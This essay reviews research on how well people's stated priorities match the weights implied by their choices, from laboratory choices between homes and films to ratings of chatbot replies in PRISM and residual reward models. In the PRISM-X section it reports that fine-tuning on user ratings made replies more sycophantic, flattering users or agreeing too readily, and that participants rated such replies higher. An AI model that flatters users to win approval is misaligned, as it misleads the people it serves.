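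In the home and film studies, each participant made 100 choices between two options described by nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Those who chose films had to watch the trailer of one of their picks afterwards, which gave them a reason to choose sincerely. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

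Morris and colleagues considered three shortcuts that people might take instead of calculating a full weighted sum:

- choosing on a single feature
- giving equal weight to every feature that matters at all
- noticing which option is better on a feature but not by how much

Some of these can be combined, which makes six possible rules, including the full weighted sum. The researchers calculated how probable each rule was given a participant's choices, with a penalty for rules flexible enough to fit many patterns. They then averaged the fitted weights across the six rules, giving more influence to the more probable ones. The method identified the correct shortcuts for more than 80% of simulated choosers. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum.

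After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones that had mattered, and named the one they had used most. They also reported which direction they preferred on each feature and how well each shortcut described their choices. Morris and colleagues combined these answers into nine stated weights per person and correlated them with that person's nine fitted weights. The correlations averaged .80 and .86 in the two home studies and .57 in the film study.

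About half the participants in the home studies had used only one feature, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. When single-feature choosers were excluded, the average correlations were still .75 and .82 for homes and .52 for films. People knew less about their shortcuts, with between 35% and 47% reporting all of them correctly, compared with 17% for guessing. A renter may know how much rent matters to her without realising that she considers only which apartment is cheaper, not by how much.

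Experts had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose forecasts of the correlation averaged .44. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of .32. The scientists' forecasts for shortcuts were accurate, averaging 36%.

The observer studies apply Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices made by one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights and shortcuts. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the participants' .80 and .57. Observers similar to the participant in age and background did no better than the rest.

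Morris and colleagues believe that introspection explains the participants' advantage, but they can't rule out that it comes from private memories or personal theories such as "I'm the kind of person who hates a small home." The distinction hardly matters for a rental site. If the result carries over, Ana would describe her weights more accurately than a stranger who had studied a hundred of her choices.

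### The Knowledge of Weights method

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) presents a shorter test called Knowledge of Weights. A participant makes 14 choices, each among three options that differ on six features, with five possible levels per feature. She then divides 100 points among the features to show how much each one counted in those choices. Because the question is about choices she has just made, it tests whether she knows how she weighed the features, which a general question about what matters to her would not do.

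To get the fitted weights, the researchers estimate a value u for every level of every feature. Fourteen choices are too few to do this for one person alone, so the method also draws on everyone else's choices. The fitted weight of feature j is the gap between its best and worst levels, as a share of all such gaps:

fitted weight of j = 100 × (max uⱼ − min uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max uᵢ − min uᵢ)

If going from the worst to the best level adds 3 points of value for rent, 2 for light and 5 for commute, the fitted weights are 30, 20 and 50. The researchers then correlate stated with fitted weights across participants, separately for each feature.

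In an earlier version of the method, from *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people chose between hypothetical high schools described by seven features. The correlations averaged .52 in a general online sample and .54 among parents of high-school-aged children. With a different set of features, the average was .48. A further study with 998 people added an overall grade for each school, which did not help.

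Even a person with perfect self-knowledge would not reach a correlation of 1 on this test. Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of seven weights, and the estimation also uses other people's choices, which pulls everyone's estimated weights towards the average. To measure this effect, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly as the real participants' stated weights implied, then estimated their weights with the same method. The correlations between stated and estimated weights averaged .79, .77 and .79 in the three studies.

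The researchers' earlier conference poster, *How Well Do Parents Know Their Own Preferences*, reported a benchmark of .89 for comparison with the .52 and .48. That benchmark came from simulated people with randomly assigned weights, which probably differed more from person to person than real weights do. Estimation error lowers a correlation less when people differ more, so the benchmarks based on real stated weights are fairer.

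Even .79 may be too high, because the simulated people always chose the option with the highest score, and real people don't always repeat their own choices. Someone who knows her weights well can still choose inconsistently, which makes the weights fitted to her choices less accurate.

The 2024 paper on the method shows how large this problem is. In one study, 239 people chose between homes in two sessions a day or two apart. Between sessions, the fitted weights correlated at only .47 and the stated weights at .76. Within the first session, stated and fitted weights correlated at .54, so people's statements matched their fitted weights slightly better than their fitted weights from another day did. The standard correction for unreliable measures puts the highest expected correlation at √(0.47 × 0.76), or .60, and the observed .54 is 90% of that. The correction overstates people's self-knowledge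 if their preferences really changed between sessions. Cash and Oppenheimer suggest that the inconsistency may itself result from poor self-knowledge.

They also simulated people with perfect self-knowledge making choices about jobs, homes, dating and colleges. They log-transformed the weights because weights that must add up to 100 can produce misleading correlations. The correlation between stated and fitted weights was only .59 to .65 for the simulated people, compared with .48 to .51 for real people, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes. The two groups differed more clearly in how often stated and fitted weights pointed to different options, which happened in 14% to 17% of real people's choices and 6% to 7% of simulated people's.

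The two-session study also works as a held-out test, because participants saw new homes in the second session. Fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices used to estimate them, but only about 83% of the choices in the other session. Stated weights predicted about 81% of those. Guessing among three homes would be right 33% of the time, so the stated weights' improvement over guessing was about 95% as large as the fitted weights' improvement.

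Stated weights can predict this well despite a modest correlation because many errors in the weights don't change which option wins. If Ana's choices imply a weight of 0.3 for light when she says 0.4, apartment A still beats B, by 0.5 points instead of 0.8. The researchers also used people's choices to work out which levels of each feature they preferred, which helped the predictions. Without a comparison against equal weights, we can't tell how much of the 81% depends on each person's own statements.

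### Why the results differ

| Study | Features | Choices per person | Correlation calculated across | Real people | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, homes | 9 | 100 | Features, for each person | .80, .86 | Observers: .63 |
| Morris and colleagues, films | 9 | 100 | Features, for each person | .57 | Observers: .32 |
| Cash and Oppenheimer, schools | 7 | 14 | People, for each feature | .52, .54, .48 | Simulated self-knowledge: .79, .77, .79 |
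| Cash and Oppenheimer, four kinds of choice | 6 | 14 | People, for each feature (transformed weights) | .48 to .51 | Simulated self-knowledge: .59 to .65 |

The home studies had the most features and the highest correlations. More features should make self-report harder, so the number of features doesn't explain the gap.

The scoring method probably matters much more. Suppose that Ana's fitted weights for rent, light and commute are 60, 30 and 10, and that she states 50, 30 and 20. Another renter, Ben, has fitted weights of 50, 30 and 20 and states 60, 30 and 10. Morris and colleagues correlate each person's stated and fitted weights across features, which gives both renters a correlation above .99, because both know that rent comes first and commute last. Cash and Oppenheimer correlate the weights across people, one feature at a time, which gives −1 for rent, because Ana has the higher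 fitted weight but states the lower one. If most people care about the same things, a person can do well on the first score just by knowing what people generally want. The observers' .63 gives an idea of how well someone can score from general knowledge and watching the choices. Mistakes like Ana's and Ben's are a problem for a site that wants to personalise its recommendations, though a site that wants one set of weights for all its renters can tolerate them.

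Rules that are not weighted sums also affect the comparison. Knowledge of Weights estimates a weight for every feature and pulls extreme weights towards the average, so a person who looks only at rent will seem to care somewhat about everything else. If she accurately reports 100% for rent, the method counts part of her answer as an error. Cash and Oppenheimer think this was rare in their studies, because only 8% of participants gave any feature more than 70 points. They suggest that long tests tire people and push them towards single-feature rules, which are also the easiest to report. Morris and colleagues acknowledge a similar concern, but their participants who didn't use single-feature rules still averaged .75 and .82 in the home studies, so these rules can't account for most of the difference.

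The two teams also treated their participants differently. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to watch how they chose, and excluded about a fifth of their recruits for the home and film studies, including those who misunderstood the questions or gave incoherent answers. The school-choice studies excluded few people for poor-quality answers. The subject of the choice matters too, since correlations were lower for films than for homes under the same scoring. When Cash and Oppenheimer used songs described by features such as tempo and "acousticness", which people rarely use to choose songs, the average correlation dropped to .39.

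Weights can also change with the task. Tversky describes a large body of evidence that equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce systematically different answers. One explanation is that a feature counts for more when it resembles the answer people give. If Ana names a fair monthly price for each apartment, she may think harder about rent than she would when choosing between two. This could have lowered self-report accuracy in some older studies, where experts judged one case at a time but may have described how they compare cases. It can't explain the difference between the two recent sets of studies, because both estimated weights from choices. It could still affect a site that fits weights to choices but has users state their weights on a general importance scale. In the school-choice studies, the correlation with fitted weights was about .39 for ratings from 1 to 9 and about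 .51 for points out of 100, although the difference was not statistically significant in any single study.

### Differences between people

In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of that spread is noise, because each person's correlation is computed from only nine pairs of numbers. But a high average can include many people whose statements are useless. Suppose each renter in a group chooses on a single feature out of nine. Those who name the right feature have a correlation of 1, and those who name a wrong one have a correlation of −.13. If 82% are right, the group averages .80, although the stated weights are worthless for the other 18%.

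A site can't easily tell who those renters are. Morris and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, attention, experience with similar choices or self-rated insight predicted accuracy, and none did reliably. Participants in the Knowledge of Weights studies rated their confidence in their stated weights at about 80 out of 100 on average, whether they were choosing jobs, homes, partners or colleges. Some people seem consistently better than others, since the distance between a person's stated and fitted weights in one session correlated at .59 with the same distance in the next. To find out whether Ana is one of the more accurate people, the site would need to test her stated weights on her own choices.

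That test needs enough choices. In the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods described by nine features. Only 12.9% named the same top feature that their choices implied, close to the 11% expected from guessing. This could mean that people know little about how they choose food, or that 27 two-way choices are too few to identify the most important of nine features. Farber also could not classify 54% of participants as following any systematic strategy.

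All these studies listed the features for people in a table, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of a feature's influence when it isn't listed. Choices from a table may also be a poor guide to what people will like. In the song study, participants chose one of three songs from descriptions, then listened to all three. Only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Among the rest, those whose stated and fitted weights were further apart tended to lose more enjoyment, but the correlation was only .22.

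## Do stated priorities predict which AI responses people prefer?

Researchers have to decide how factual each chatbot reply is before they can test whether factuality affects the ratings of a person who says she wants factual answers. Chen and colleagues measured the same attributes in three ways for 1,396 participants in the PRISM dataset. Participants' stated priorities matched their ratings under one measure but not under another.

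### Comparing replies to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues analysed seven of the attributes whose importance participants had rated on sliders: values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. After rating the attributes, each participant had about six conversations, some on any subject and others about personal values or a controversial topic. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recorded each rating as a score out of 100 but hid the number from participants so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The analysis covers 29,347 of these opening replies from 21 models.

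People ask different questions and use sliders differently, so a reply with 80 points from one person may be no better than a reply with 60 from another. Chen and colleagues therefore compared only replies to the same prompt, rated by the same person. In simplified form, their model is

rating = conversation average + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖSₖ)xₖ + model effect + position effect + error

where xₖ is how much of attribute k the reply has, βₖ is the average weight on that attribute, and Sₖ is how important this person says it is. The test is whether γₖ is positive, which would mean that people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more. The model and position effects allow for the fact that some models, and some places on the screen, get higher ratings in general.

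Because importance ratings cluster near the top of the scale, Chen and colleagues converted them into relative priorities by subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. This can magnify trivial differences. Someone who rates factuality 95 and everything else 90 gets the same relative priorities as someone who rates factuality 95 and everything else 20.

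### Three measures of one attribute

A text proxy is a property that a computer can calculate from the reply. For "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words that don't start a sentence. For safety, they counted phrases such as "be careful". These measures are crude. For example, a reply full of wrong dates would score well on factuality.

A composite combines twelve text features, including five that the survey did not cover, such as length and refusal language. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening reply performed on each attribute. The researchers used these ratings to find which text features were associated with each attribute, such as perceived creativity, and weighted the features accordingly.

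A profile is based on other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the reply, not on the reply's text. If other people found a model's replies factual, all its replies count as factual. To keep people's priorities from affecting the measure, Chen and colleagues removed the part of each perception that the rater's own priorities could predict. They also built the profiles and composites from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

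Stated importance barely changed the weight on the text proxies, where the average γ was 0.08, not significantly different from zero. The average γ was 0.42 for composites and 0.93 for profiles, both clearly above zero. The profile value means that when a person's relative priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher, a reply one standard deviation better on that attribute's profile gains an extra 0.93 rating points.

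| Attribute | Text proxy | Link between proxy and perceived attribute | γ for proxy | γ for profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Fluency | Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | 0.09 | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | 0.01 | −0.36 | 0.71 |
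| Diversity | Phrases that introduce viewpoints | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Phrases that urge caution | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

The γ values in the table come from a single model that includes all three measures. In that model, γ averaged 0.00 for proxies, 0.33 for composites and 0.85 for profiles. Most individual values are imprecise, with standard errors of around 0.3.

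The middle column suggests why the proxies failed. It gives the standardised association between each proxy and participants' own ratings of the attribute, after allowing for the other text features. For five of the seven attributes, this association was almost zero. Numbers and capitalised words had an association of 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. A stated feature can therefore fail a test because the builder measured it badly, even though the person described her preferences correctly. Someone who rewards factual replies, for example, will seem to ignore that priority in a model that uses numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. The letting site also used a poor proxy when it estimated sunlight from window size.

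### Is measurement the right explanation?

Averaging might explain some of the profiles' success, because a profile combines many people's perceptions, which cancels out much of the noise. When Chen and colleagues built profiles from two separate halves of the raters, the correlation between the halves ranged from 0.35 for safety to 0.83 for fluency. Composites describe individual replies, so comparing them with profiles could have tested whether averaging mattered, but they predicted new perceptions too poorly to settle the question, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. The composites' average γ did not differ significantly from that of proxies or profiles after correction for multiple comparisons. Fluency and helpfulness had the most reproducible profiles and the highest γ, which is what we would expect if averaging mattered, but safety did fairly well despite having the least reproducible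 profile. Even if averaging did help, the lesson about measurement mostly holds, since noise is one of the things that makes a measure bad.

A more serious worry is that the profiles just reflect which models are good. The seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92 across models, so people nearly always rated a model they found factual as helpful and fluent too. When Chen and colleagues removed the quality the profiles shared, the average γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. They also paired each priority with the wrong profile, such as factuality with creativity. Across six mismatches, the average γ was −0.06 and the highest was 0.28. People's priorities therefore match specific attributes. But two models rarely differ much on one attribute while matching on the rest, so 0.29 is probably a better guide than 0.93 to how much priorities change ratings in practice.

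Noise in individual ratings can't explain the gap between proxies and profiles, because both tests used the same ratings. It would be a problem for a study that fitted weights to each person separately, as the laboratory studies of self-knowledge did. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in the weight they gave to length, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 when ratings are scaled to each person's own spread. But weights fitted to one half of a person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, averaged over all features, with weights fitted to the other half. The correlation was at most 0.04 even in simulations with real differences of the estimated size. With six conversations per person, a study that fitted weights this way would therefore find almost no self-knowledge even if people knew their own priorities perfectly.

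Some evidence also counts against the measurement explanation. If it were right, stated importance should have raised the weights of the fluency and diversity proxies the most, because these had the clearest links with perceived attributes, but it didn't. Even those links were weak, though, so this is a poor test. People may also differ little in how they weight some proxies, which would leave little for their priorities to predict. After correcting for testing many features, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people for only two of the seven proxies, fluency and factuality.

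Experiments that don't require measuring text offer another check. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Prizes and probabilities are numbers, so they leave little room for measurement error. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of people's choices on 13 new pairs without any personal information, 71% from their written instructions, and 74% from their earlier choices. The instructions therefore improved prediction about two-thirds as much as the choices did. This fits the measurement explanation. However, people could look back at their choices while writing, whereas PRISM participants stated their priorities before their first conversation.

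People can mispredict their own preferences even when the features are measured well. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people chose which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. The researchers set four features of each email themselves, so a crude text proxy can't explain the misprediction. Effort to compose was the only feature that significantly predicted choices, and urgency had almost no correlation with them. Each person made only 15 comparisons, so individual results are noisy here too.

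Alternatively, people's stated general priorities may be accurate but seldom matter in a particular conversation. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares PRISM participants' general descriptions of good AI behaviour with the reasons people gave for specific preferences in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Tone came up in 25.5% of the general descriptions but only 3.6% of the specific reasons, while fairness came up in 11.5% and 0.7%, respectively. The two groups had different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

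### The feature nobody asked about

Length had the largest weight of the twelve text features. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusal language lowered the rating by 2.14 points. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies designed to match the survey.

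The PRISM researchers had told the models to use no more than 50 words, so people may have preferred longer replies because they had room for a useful detail, not because people like padding. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. Whether a preference for length should count in a reward model depends partly on which of these explanations is right. The weight was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations on any subject.

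Participants' explanations of their choices would not have revealed how much length mattered. Their ratings of how much each attribute had counted were associated with how well they thought the reply had performed on it (standardised association 0.55), but hardly at all with its measured length (0.03). Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be describing her impression accurately without noticing that length helped to create it.

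People did reveal their taste for length when they commented in their own words. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer replies in the feedback that participants gave after each conversation. By this measure, 7% of participants asked for shorter replies at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones. People who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. If the trend holds at the extreme, a person who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would have a length weight about six points lower than someone who never mentioned length, which is enough to cancel the average preference for longer replies.

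The pattern also held, more weakly, when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. An independent coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests that the rules flagged, and estimated that the rules missed around four-fifths of all such requests. Relative priorities among the seven attributes, by contrast, did not detectably predict the weight on length. A builder who wants to know how long someone's answers should be would probably do better to ask about length than about helpfulness. But the participants wrote their comments after reading replies, so the study doesn't show that asking beforehand would work as well.

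### Predicting held-out ratings

Chen and colleagues then tested whether knowing something about a person helps predict which of two replies she will rate higher. They used the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations and held out whole conversations. The baseline was a pooled model, which used the same text-feature weights for everyone and accounted for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. It ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly.

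| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add stated priorities, applied to profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Add reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Add the person's own fitted weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
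| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add concrete feedback from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Use a stronger pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions of which reply people preferred, even when Chen and colleagues applied them to profiles. The link with profiles is real but tiny. It adjusts predicted scores by a point or less, while the best and worst replies in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so it rarely changes which of two replies comes out ahead. Adding priorities through profiles did reduce the squared error of the predicted scores slightly.

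Concrete feedback, mainly requests about length, was the only personal information for which the interval around the gain was entirely above zero. The gain was 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct pair in 770, and the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. A pooled model that used decision trees to combine features more flexibly gained more than eight times as much. A builder with only a few conversations per person would therefore gain more from improving the model of what people like in general.

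A person's own fitted weights predicted her preferences no better than her stated priorities applied to profiles, so these results don't show that observing people works better than asking them. Neither method predicted much with six conversations, and the obvious next step is to collect more choices from each person.

### A hundred choices per reader

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) did this for creative writing. Sixty people first answered a survey about how much and why they read, their favourite genres, and how important they considered twelve qualities such as "rich characters" and "original style". Each person then chose the extract they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The extracts were about 150 words long and came from novels, amateur stories, poems and texts written by language models. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often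 than expected by chance, so there were plenty of individual differences to predict.

In the headline results, readers' past choices predicted their new ones much better than their stated priorities did. A language model fine-tuned on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Models trained on many readers' choices together with their survey answers were 51% to 62% accurate on new choices by the same readers. A model trained to predict the majority choice of the three readers was right 67.7% of the time, but that is a different task from predicting one person's choices.

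The 75.8% is too high, though, because Chung and colleagues tested each personal model after every one of ten rounds of training and kept the best test score. If you flipped a coin for each of the ten test pairs, repeated this ten times and kept the best score, you would average about 74%. The rounds of training build on one another, so their scores are not independent and chance raises the best one by less than in the coin-flip example, but the inflation could still be large.

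The gap almost disappears in comparisons without this problem. A logistic regression trained on a reader's own 90 choices was right about 62% of the time. The language model o4-mini, given only the reader's survey answers and demographic details, was right 61% of the time. This doesn't show that the survey answers helped, because o4-mini may have reached that accuracy by predicting what most readers like. Without any information about the readers, it predicted majority choices as well as the fine-tuned model did. Swapping in another reader's answers, as in the test of Ana's ratings, would show what the survey adds.

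Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few, or that the stated preferences may contradict the choices. The survey also measured preferences imperfectly because it asked about reading in general, and a reader who values a gripping plot can't find much of one in a 150-word extract. Some stated tastes did match the choices. All nine readers in one group whose choices favoured suspense had said they liked crime, mystery or thriller fiction.

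### Two years later, with new models

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants to talk to four models and compare them without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama, an open-weight language model. The second was Llama fine-tuned on everyone's earlier PRISM ratings. The third used the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each person's tastes. The fourth was given a written description of the person in its prompt. For some participants, this description contained only demographic details, while for others it also summarised their stated wishes and past conversations.

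| Model | Chosen as best opening reply |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% |
| Prompted with a description of the person | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning on other people's ratings provided most of the gain. The additional benefit of the personal code was borderline significant for opening replies and only 1.46 points out of 100 in ratings of whole conversations. Chen and colleagues also found that pooled data provided most of the gain, but the two studies are not independent, because Kirk and colleagues trained their models on the same PRISM ratings.

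The written descriptions may have done poorly because the prompted models wrote shorter replies, rather than because stated preferences are useless or worse. Their opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for ordinary Llama and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be chosen or ranked first. The richer descriptions also earned a higher average rating (59) than demographics alone (52). Because those descriptions mixed stated wishes with past ratings, we can't tell how much the wishes helped on their own. Kirk and colleagues also caution that they used small models and didn't optimise the prompts, so stronger models might make better use of the same descriptions.

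Participants rewarded length. With length held constant, they also gave higher ratings to specific replies and to sycophantic ones, which flattered the user or agreed too readily. Fine-tuning on the PRISM ratings had increased both traits. A survey of stated priorities would be unlikely to reveal a taste for flattery, since few people would say they want it.

The weak results probably aren't due to out-of-date statements. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it when invited to, but most of the changes were small. Over the same two years, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

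The ratings were probably consistent enough to allow better predictions. Participants in PRISM-X both rated and ranked the same four conversations, which gives a rough measure of repeat agreement. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time and, judging from the rank correlation of 0.57, on about 78% of pairs. The pooled model's 65.8% on the original PRISM replies is well below that 78%. The original replies came from a more varied set of models, which should have made them easier to tell apart, so the room for improvement may be even larger.

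## How is a residual term added, and do the weights keep their meaning?

When stated features predict only part of what people choose, a builder can keep them and let a learned residual term, r, supply the rest:

R = w·φ + r

The builder has to decide which part to fit first and what information r may use, and both decisions affect what the weights mean.

### The order of fitting

Joint fitting adjusts w and r together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This usually fits the data best because each part can adapt to the other.

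The builder can also fit the stated features first. In ordinary regression, that means subtracting the weighted sum's predictions from the data and training r on what remains. Subtraction doesn't work for choices, because Ana's pick of apartment A over B is not a number. The builder instead freezes the weights, keeps w·φ in the formula, and trains r to make the choices more probable. A choice that the stated features already gave a 95% probability has little effect on r, while one they gave only 20% has sixteen times the effect.

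Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used this order to train robots. They started from a rough reward that a person or a language model had written, or that an algorithm had extracted from demonstrations. They kept this reward fixed and trained a neural residual on comparisons between stretches of robot behaviour, mostly judged by a simulated teacher. Starting from the rough reward greatly reduced the feedback needed. In a button-pressing task where the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, robots with a hand-written starting reward succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for robots that learned the whole reward from comparisons.

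OpenAI used the reverse order in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, took a reward model already trained on comparisons of helpfulness and added a weighted sum of rule scores to it. A language model estimated how likely it was that each rule's description fitted a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The researchers then fitted the weights on 18 to 23 such scores, with the learned reward frozen, by minimising

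loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply))

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. The rules came from a company policy rather than from users, and the replies used for fitting were synthetic. In human evaluations, a score combining safety with the avoidance of needless refusals reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 after training on human safety labels and 95.8 after training on helpfulness alone.

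Weights fitted in this order are corrections to the learned reward. If that reward already penalises judgmental replies, the rule against them needs little extra weight, even if the trait matters a lot. The same rule could need a much larger weight with a different reward model.

### A learned feature for each driver

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) tested a residual on people's preferences about driving. The reward for a simulated car had four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. The researchers chose these themselves rather than asking the participants. They added the residual as a fifth feature, a small neural network that took as input the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from another car.

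Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of trajectories. For each pair, an algorithm used the driver's earlier answers to pick two plausible but different sets of weights for the four features, then showed the best trajectory it could find for each set. Katz and colleagues used the first 70 answers for training and the other 30 for selecting networks. Training started from the weights estimated with the four features alone, then adjusted those weights and the network together. They ran this training 40 times for each person, kept the five networks that did best on the 30 selection pairs, and averaged their accuracy on 75 further pairs that were the same for everyone.

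Adding the network raised accuracy by 2% to 21% for every participant except user 3, whose choices the four features had already predicted best. The smaller gains also tended to go to people whose choices were already well predicted. A 2% gain on 75 pairs is only one or two extra correct predictions, so the smallest gains could be chance, but fourteen gains out of fifteen would be much less likely by chance.

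Adding the fifth feature also made the model's best trajectories differ more between participants. With four features, they were almost identical for everyone except one participant, who had often chosen cars that drove backwards. With five, all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

It is less clear that the network learned anything the four features lacked. For user 1, its output peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped when the car was close to the other car, so it partly repeated the heading and collision features, though it changed their shape. The hand-coded heading feature penalised facing backwards much more than facing sideways, while the network's output fell to its minimum soon after the car turned away from straight ahead. The output was also higher just to the left of the other car, which may reflect a wish to keep up with traffic.

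For some participants, the network favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone who read only the weights would have overestimated how much those drivers cared about heading.

The network's inputs were nearly the same quantities that the hand-coded features used, so the gains may come from combining known information better. A flexible model of the four hand-coded features would have helped to check this. The study also had little chance of revealing missing features, because every training and test trajectory was the best one for some set of weights on the hand-coded features. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their queries relied entirely on those features, and propose alternating between learning features and choosing new queries.

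### Why the weights can become arbitrary

The heading weights are a symptom of overlap, the residual's ability to reproduce information that the stated features already carry. If r can express any weighted sum of the features, then for any set of numbers δ

w·φ + r = (w + δ)·φ + (r − δ·φ)

Both sides give every option the same score, so they predict the same choices and have the same accuracy and log-likelihood on any test. Ana's weight for light can therefore fall from 0.4 to zero, as in the earlier example, or turn negative. With δ = −0.6, the weight becomes −0.2, which suggests that she likes dark apartments, while the residual adds 0.6 for every hour of sun. Collecting more of her choices would not help, because both versions fit every choice equally well.

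The version that training produces depends on details such as the starting values, how fast each part learns and when training stops. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) give a minimal example in *deepregression*, a guide to a software package. They generated 1,000 data points from Y = 2x + noise, then fitted a model with one weight on x and a neural network that also received x. The weight came out at 0.91, compared with 2.01 from ordinary regression on the same data, so the network was fitting more than half of a relationship that a single weight can describe.

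The same thing happens with real data. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) predicted the turning forces at people's joints from motion sensors. The network absorbed almost all of the linear relationship, and the readable part of the model seemed to show that a sensor on the shank had no effect. Clear patterns appeared only after the researchers corrected for the overlap.

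Freezing the weights doesn't prevent overlap either. In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the starting reward, so it favoured the opposite of the task. The residual learned to undo the reversal, and the robot still reached a 100% success rate. This correction is useful if the starting reward might be wrong, but anyone who read the fixed part of that model to learn the robot's goal would have concluded that it was the opposite of the real one.

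### What held-out accuracy misses

Transport researchers have studied this problem closely because they need the weights as well as the predictions. They divide a traveller's weight on time by the weight on cost to find how much the traveller would pay to save a minute, and governments use these figures to judge new roads and railways.

Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, propose the Learning Multinomial Logit. The multinomial logit extends the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options, and their version adds a neural network's output to each option's weighted sum. To find out whether the weights survive, they simulated people who chose between two options using a known formula:

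score = −1·p + 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 1·(q × c)

The imagined modeller knows that p, a and b matter but doesn't know that q and c matter only in combination. In each of 100 runs, the researchers fitted several models to 1,000 simulated choices and tested them on 200 more.

| Model | Test accuracy | Error in weight on p | Error in weight on a | Error in the ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula with fitted weights | 77% | 6% | 14% | 11% |
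| Weighted sum of all five attributes, no residual | 66% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| Residual with separate inputs (only q and c) | 76% | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| Residual with shared inputs (all five) | 75% | 60% | 74% | 460% |

The two residual models differ in accuracy by one point. With separate inputs, the model recovered the ratio about as well as a modeller who knew the true formula. With shared inputs, it missed by 460% on average. A ratio becomes very large when the weight in its denominator is near zero, so a few runs may have inflated that average. But in a statistical test that allows for sampling error, the fitted ratio was compatible with the true one in only 37% of runs with shared inputs, compared with 94% with separate inputs.

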